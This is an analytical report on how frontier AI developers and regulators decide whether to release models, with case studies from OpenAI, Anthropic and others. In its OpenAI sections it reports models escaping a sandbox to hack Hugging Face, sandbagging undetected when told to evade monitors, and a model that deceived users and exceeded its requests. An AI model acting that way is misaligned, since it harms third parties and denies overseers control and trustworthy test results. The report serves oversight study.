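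OpenAI's lawyers responded by getting Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the test went ahead. Campbell's point about precedent is good, because the rules are easiest to follow when a test is low-risk.

According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Altman had said in 2024 that he disagreed with her recollection. In his defence, ChatGPT ran on a type of model that customers could already use, and few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much. But if executives tell directors only about launches they expect to be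 important, the directors depend on the executives' forecasts.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. The board had the formal authority to remove him but could not make its decision last. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

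OpenAI's reply relies on a law firm's review, which its new board summarized publicly in March 2024. The review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and found that his conduct did not require it. This fairly answers the claim that directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it answers concerns about oversight less well, because directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether his models are safe.

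In 2026, Mira Murati testified about a claim, made while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that a model was exempt from safety review. Reviewers can examine only the models they receive, so whoever grants exemptions partly controls which models are reviewed. The current framework partly addresses this by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases, though OpenAI's leadership can still act without the group.

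At the trial, Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

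### The conditions of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Altman argued at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions, several of which concern who can stop a release.

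The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which still appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if it falls within the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

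These powers go further than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the committee receive information and review decisions but leaves the power to reverse them with the full board. The committee also does not have to prove that a model crossed a threshold, so an executive could not easily dismiss its reason for acting.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's alignment research, joined in September 2026 and has the kind of knowledge a committee needs to challenge a technical argument.

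Besides knowledge, the committee needs staff, time and independence from the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. Its September review also counted Kolter as the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, but the rest would still be overseeing a company they also help to run.

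OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Under a narrow definition, a dispute over whether to delay a launch for another month of testing could be treated as commercial and kept from the committee.

### The pauses of 2026

The year's most serious failure happened in July during testing, when nobody was proposing to release a model. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

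Not For Private Gain used OpenAI's technical report to reconstruct the earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. The people responding to the incident therefore effectively approved the risk. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

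After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company later disclosed.

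Senior researchers explained the new precautions to reporters, but it is not publicly known who ordered the pauses or what part, if any, the committee played. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept a delay after something has gone wrong. The June decision was the harder test because the evidence was ambiguous and stopping would have looked like an overreaction.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

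On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Two days later the company released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

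OpenAI argued that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

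Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI says this happened mostly under such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But an approver who relies on tests has to consider whether a model can fake them, even if it has rarely done so without being told to.

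Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test based on the attack related to the model's training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This candour is useful, but it would have been more useful before the release, to whoever had to approve it.

The decision also fits poorly with the framework. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it paused, specified safeguards and simply published them elsewhere. That reading is possible, but it would still mean that OpenAI set the standard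 the model had to meet in the weeks when it was preparing to release it.

Under the framework, Altman or his delegate made the final decision. Neither the announcement nor the safety overview names the decision-maker, gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which would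 have made both faults more dangerous.

OpenAI gave up a finished product close to its launch date over behaviour that customers might not have noticed for some time. This is the best public evidence that its process can lead it to refuse a release. The company lost less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and it published a system card for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

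Deception is not one of the three abilities the framework tracks. It matters mainly when a model is already dangerous in another way, because the safeguards must then cover the possibility that the model itself causes the harm. The cancellation could therefore have been an ordinary application of the rules, a decision by executives to go beyond them, or an intervention by the committee. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that no private company should be making it.

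Decisions like this depend on the staff who run the tests. Kolter testified in May that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and the teams he listed included the Preparedness team, which works on the framework (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A report that OpenAI has disbanded that team is disputed. If it is true, either the change came after Kolter testified or he did not mention it. Moving the same people to other teams might do little harm, but losing a team whose main job is to look for severe risks would leave the Safety Advisory Group with less evidence to review.

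### Whether the committee has used its power to halt a release

No public record shows the Safety and Security Committee ordering OpenAI to halt a release. But Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back.

A request may achieve as much as an order if the company accepts it. But Kolter, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, doesn't identify the models, the dates or the reasons. The delays may have come before the October 2025 agreements, in which case we can learn little from them about the new powers. It is also unclear whether the committee found problems the staff had missed or asked for time the staff already wanted.

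The lack of a public halt is only weak evidence about whether the committee is attentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, and that an inattentive committee never publicly halts a release. If an attentive committee would do so in only 5% of years, because it settles most problems privately, then a year without a public halt lowers the probability that the committee is attentive from 50% to about 49%. If an attentive committee would do so in half of all years, a year without one lowers the probability to about 33%. Kolter's testimony suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

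Nobody outside OpenAI can check that without records like those Congress required for the surveillance court. The attorneys general could get them because their agreements require OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to give the date and circumstances of every delay, halt and required safeguard, and to describe the committee's role in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

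## How Anthropic decides under its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, make the final decisions about catastrophic risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of these decisions afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the rules. The policy is voluntary and covers only the worst dangers, such as threats to human survival. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, as OpenAI does.

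### From a draft report to a decision

Most of the procedure concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A system card mainly describes one model's test results. A Risk Report assesses the danger from all of the company's public models, and from any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Its authors have to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Each report goes through four steps:

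1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and deployment can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

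Sending directors the criticism along with the report is a good rule because they can see the staff's doubts as well as the finished argument, but they see the criticism after the decision has been made.

The policy does not specify what happens if the two executives disagree. If both must agree, the officer can veto the chief executive's decision. But the officer is an employee, and the policy provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Both executives also read the same expert report, so the second signature probably adds much less than an independent review would.

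Anthropic doesn't wait for a Risk Report to release a model. When it releases a significantly more capable one, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The fourth step applies only to Risk Reports, so the board might not formally receive the full assessment and the objections to it until months after a launch. Directors surely hear about major launches sooner, and the Trust gets regular briefings, but it is easier to make a briefing reassuring than a file that includes critics' comments.

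### When the board and the Trust must approve

The two executives cannot decide alone if their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the danger a company's own models add to the danger rival models already pose. In a hypothetical example, four developers' models together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and a fifth developer's model would raise it to 11%. The fifth developer can argue that it adds only one percentage point. Each of the other four can argue much the same, so nobody feels responsible for the total 11% risk.

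When this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is the strongest check in the policy, but the executives largely control when it applies. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The executives can also avoid the extra approval by concluding that the absolute risk is low. That conclusion may well be honest and correct, but their own staff prepare the evidence for it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, but this helps only if it first concludes that they do.

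### Checks on the two executives

At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final Risk Report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with very few redactions. Before July, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the full version. Anthropic narrowed the rule because the company was growing and some of the information was extremely sensitive. A bad argument is still hard to hide from 200 colleagues, many of whom will understand the subject. However, they are employees and many presumably own stock, which may limit their independence.

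Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. These channels are for violations of the policy, so an employee who thinks the executives followed every step and still reached the wrong answer can only criticise the draft or complain about the decision afterwards. The yearly outside review also checks only whether the company followed procedure.

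The breaches Anthropic has disclosed from the policy's first year were small. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work.

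Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not tell whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets this description. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. This power is a better safeguard than the compulsory review, because the trustees can use it even if the executives don't agree that a model is dangerous.

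Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve its choice. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But their review can come after the decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, when the executives have already approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. A critical review can embarrass the company and improve the next report, but it can stop a release only if the release was still some weeks away. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

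### What version 3 changed

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required particular safeguards for models with particular abilities. A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed a set of protections against misuse and theft called ASL-3.

The policy set two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to apply ASL-3 security and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. A model crossed the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic then had to apply at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by governments.

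Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, it had to find equally good temporary measures or withdraw the model.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
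| When the board and Trust hear of it | Before the company goes ahead | After approval, unless marginal risk plays a major role |
| What happens if safeguards fall short | Temporary equivalents, or limits on deployment and training | No general duty to stop |
| What ordinary staff see | Summaries | A version with very few redactions |
| Outside review of the substance | Expert advice, with no duty to publish a review | Compulsory in some cases, or if the Trust asks |

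A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. According to GovAI, the first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. It also argued that fixed thresholds gave a company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, when doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest level of security against theft was not yet possible.

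GovAI at first disliked the new version but later cautiously defended it. Its researchers thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to retain one it would break, and they valued the Risk Reports, which also cover internal models. But they warned that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

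They suggested that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic's argument about rivals explains why the company won't promise to stop, but not why its directors shouldn't vote before it continues. A vote might take a few days and would not give any rival the lead.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds uncomfortably close to decisions that depended on them. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy dropped that threshold. On 26 May Anthropic revised the higher weapons threshold. Two weeks later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the revised threshold.

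Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for the May change, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that partly served as the written case. But if a company keeps revising a standard as its models approach it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves the wording or lowers the standard. Because the board approves each revision, directors have more formal control over the wording of the thresholds than over most of the releases to which the thresholds apply.

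### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's commercial arm, and its main addition to this legal form is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and a vacant fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

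The trustees are distinguished people, but none of them made a career in AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees can hire or consult experts, and their new power to order outside reviews partly makes up for their lack of research experience. Without such help, they would find it hard to challenge a technical argument that 200 employees had already accepted.

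The Trust is entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. When the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of these directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, including when Fable 5 was released, Amodei could therefore have won a vote in which all of the Trust's directors opposed him.

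Under the published rules, the Trust can refuse its approval when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk. It also gets advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. Otherwise it has to act through the directors it elects and can remove. The threat of removal is serious in a long dispute, but replacing a director takes too long to stop a launch planned for next week. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, but the published rules give it a narrower power to do so.

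### Who could overrule the Trust

Stockholders must have some way to change the Trust's powers, but outsiders have had trouble finding out what it is. Before Anthropic began preparing to sell shares to the public, its charter let stockholders convert the Trust's special shares into ordinary ones only with the Trust's consent. loops presumed that the agreement governing the Trust lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve it. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a separate one that may restrict how the Trust chooses directors.

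Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, confirms that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also introduces a single share, for a company owned by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive another class of shares, with votes on only a few matters.

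By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Their special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people whose decisions the Trust oversees are one of the two groups that can jointly override it. Amodei is a founder, as is his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs its board.

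In this arrangement's favor, outside investors cannot remove the Trust just because it has cost them money, and the founders need their staff's support. But OpenAI's staff, many of whom had a financial interest in the outcome, forced their board to reinstate its chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees may be more concerned about safety, but they would face a similar conflict of interest and, unlike OpenAI's staff, would have a formal vote.

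Some scholars worry about the opposite problem, that guardians of a company's mission will be too powerful. Fortune (2026) reports that they call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars fear such guardians can harm investors and defeat the purpose they are supposed to serve. The comparison is fair because Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but their direct powers over a release are so limited that, for now, the greater danger is that they will do too little.

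### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety policy had little to do with the company's best-known act of restraint, its decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Version 2.2 of the policy listed serious hacking as an ability that needed investigation but set no threshold for it. Version 3 dropped the subject, as GovAI pointed out in its review of that version. A revision on 2 April only confirmed that Anthropic was free to pause development in cases the policy did not cover.

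The executives deserve credit for giving up sales when no rule required it, and their decision is evidence that they will not release everything the policy allows. But they restricted the model at their own discretion and could have lifted the restriction the same way. The policy did not specify what would have to change before a general release, and it did not require a board vote.

Letting staff use the model was the less cautious decision, since Anthropic allowed only a day for the alignment review. Under the current policy, the company must discuss in its Risk Reports how it made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. That should encourage some honesty, but the executives who approve the reports will usually have made the decisions themselves.

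### What METR found

On 20 October 2026, METR, the independent evaluator that helped test Mythos 5, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

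A conclusion that depends on a model's weaknesses stops holding as the model improves. The two executives may therefore have made the right decision, but the same argument will not support the next decision. Their finding of low risk also let them decide without further approval. If they had found high risk, they might have had to rely on marginal risk and ask the board and the Trust for approval.

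METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review should catch problems like this, which nobody could have found from the public report alone. The policy did not require this review, because Anthropic had not yet declared that it had crossed the AI research threshold. The company deserves credit for letting METR see the evidence and publish an unflattering account of it.

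In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR also used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

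The executives had therefore approved a report that understated one of the most important measures in their policy, and the public correction came at least two months later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as the company's. METR's candour is some reassurance, though the company under review still chose which evidence the public could see.

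### Crossing the AI research threshold

Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It attributed this to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not to what it had observed from current models.

Under the policy, a company meets the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, or two years of progress in one, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration likely. If a normal year of progress improves models as much as a ninefold increase in resources would, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

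METR's estimate does not by itself prove that Anthropic had reached this point. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy compares progress in AI abilities as a whole with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to it. In July, Anthropic had also said it would not count a case where AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic made its announcement five days after METR's assessment, but the public record does not show whether the assessment led to it.

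At this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models systematically for misalignment. Its own staff must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Risk Reports must cover progress on all this work.

None of these plans requires the company to slow down. It has committed to delay development and deployment in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all of its competitors can make such an argument, it must match their precautions. Neither commitment applies if some rivals are close behind and careless.

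Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security for dramatic acceleration, unless Anthropic used the exception in the footnote. Anthropic still recommends comparable security for the whole industry at that capability level, along with controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. But it no longer promises to meet those standards alone.

The incentives make this more worrying. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. So the executives must judge the danger of something they have told investors they need to achieve. They may also have to rely on evidence that AI models helped produce, and Anthropic warns that the models might have manipulated it.

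The announcement may not make outside review compulsory. The policy requires one for a redacted report that covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic based its announcement on models it does not yet have. The Responsible Scaling Officer could reasonably decide that no existing model qualifies. The question would not matter if the Trust requested a review anyway.

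## Review councils, risk owners and ethics boards at other companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft identify, at least by job title, who makes the final decision on a release. Google DeepMind names a committee but not its members, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, doesn't identify a decision-maker. The published governance rules of Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI don't give the board or an outside body an explicit veto.

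The rules come from the companies' safety frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta released its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, just before xAI became SpaceXAI.

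| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | What the governance rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Launch Review forum | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Who sits on the forum and who can overrule it |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams advise | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Internal governance staff and the board | What happens if the two officers disagree |
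| Microsoft | Unnamed authors of a written recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | Which executives decide and who advises them |
| SpaceXAI | Not stated | Not stated | Legal and compliance reviewers | Who decides, and who can object |

### How the four companies decide

Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". This body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has crossed a threshold. It is presumably the Launch Review forum, which, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which only makes recommendations, mostly on long-term questions. The council's members include directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Less is publicly known about the people who approve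 releases.

The company used to be more specific. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, named several councils that could review the response to a dangerous model, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 added a governance section, but its single paragraph merely asserts that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reasonably calls the section thin. Google may want to keep reviewers' names private so that other people can't lobby them, but it could still publish their job titles and voting rule.

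Meta's framework is clearer but contradicts itself. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In another, the Director handles deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The Director could therefore release a model alone under the first passage but is mainly an adviser under the second. Either way, the Director works under the Chief AI Officer and would find it hard to resist a launch that the officer wanted.

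The two officers also decide which risk threshold a model has reached, which determines the safeguards it needs before release. Meta plans to let employees report breaches anonymously, but every report will eventually reach these officers as well as the internal governance staff. An employee who thinks the officers approved a model improperly may be reluctant to use that channel.

Microsoft's executives receive the test results and a written recommendation. The recommendation must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the release will be secure and trustworthy. Because the framework describes only a recommendation in favour of release, the executives may see a single option, as the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied nearly always did.

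Microsoft gives executives an unusual extra duty to judge whether the people behind the recommendation made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Executives who can't assess a virology test may still be able to tell whether the testers tried hard. At Microsoft, experts independent of the development team also decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the people who built a model can't rule out outside review themselves.

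SpaceXAI promises in its framework to release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who determines this. The company appoints "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but it doesn't identify them or state any role for them in releases.

The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), also named no approver, but it did set numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The honesty limit was very lax, but an outsider with access to the results could have checked whether a release met both limits.

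The June version has neither number and relies on "an overall judgment". It also drops a line about periodic audits by the risk owners. Replacing fixed limits with judgment is defensible, because limits become outdated as models and tests change, but it makes the choice of who judges much more important.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, moved Meta from sixth place to fourth. It moved xAI from fourth to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The grades cover much more than deployment approval, so they are only weak evidence about how companies handle it.

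### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, but companies can also prove compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta said it would not sign.

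The safety chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a large company can normally satisfy this requirement as follows:

1. Oversight: a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
2. Ownership: the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
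3. Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This person must not also run research or product development.
4. Assurance: someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as making one director responsible for oversight.

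The Code does not specify who must approve a release. A company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it could leave that determination to the chief executive, a committee or the head of research.

The Code requires the company to justify accepting the risk in a report to the EU's AI Office and to describe how it made the decision, including whether independent evaluators influenced it. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days for the full report, but the company must still send its reasons for accepting the risk without delay. European regulators may therefore learn who approved a model even if the public doesn't.

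The third responsibility would be awkward for Meta. Its Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards. When Meta created the post in 2025, it appointed Alexandr Wang, who also led the company's new superintelligence laboratory. The Code would usually require someone else at executive level to do the monitoring. Meta did not sign the Code, so it can try to satisfy the law in another way.

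California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific about how companies should organise themselves. It requires large frontier developers to describe, in their published frameworks, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law mentions internal use separately because its definition of "deploy", reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers only making a model available to others. Developers must also describe their internal governance practices for ensuring they follow the framework.

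The California statute doesn't require a risk officer, a board committee or a particular approver. SpaceXAI's governance section comes close to restating the law. In it, the company promises practices that meet legal requirements and ensure that it follows its framework, and mentions legal and compliance reviews. If that is enough to comply, the public learns almost nothing from the governance requirement.

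Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors accused of wrongdoing do not receive the reports. The board is entitled to this information but does not get a vote on releases.

### The three lines model

The Code's division of responsibilities resembles the three lines model, which banks and many other large companies use to organise risk management. At a bank, the traders are the first line, because they take risks and have to manage them. The second line, the risk and compliance departments, sets limits and monitors the traders. The third line, internal audit, checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and reports to the board.

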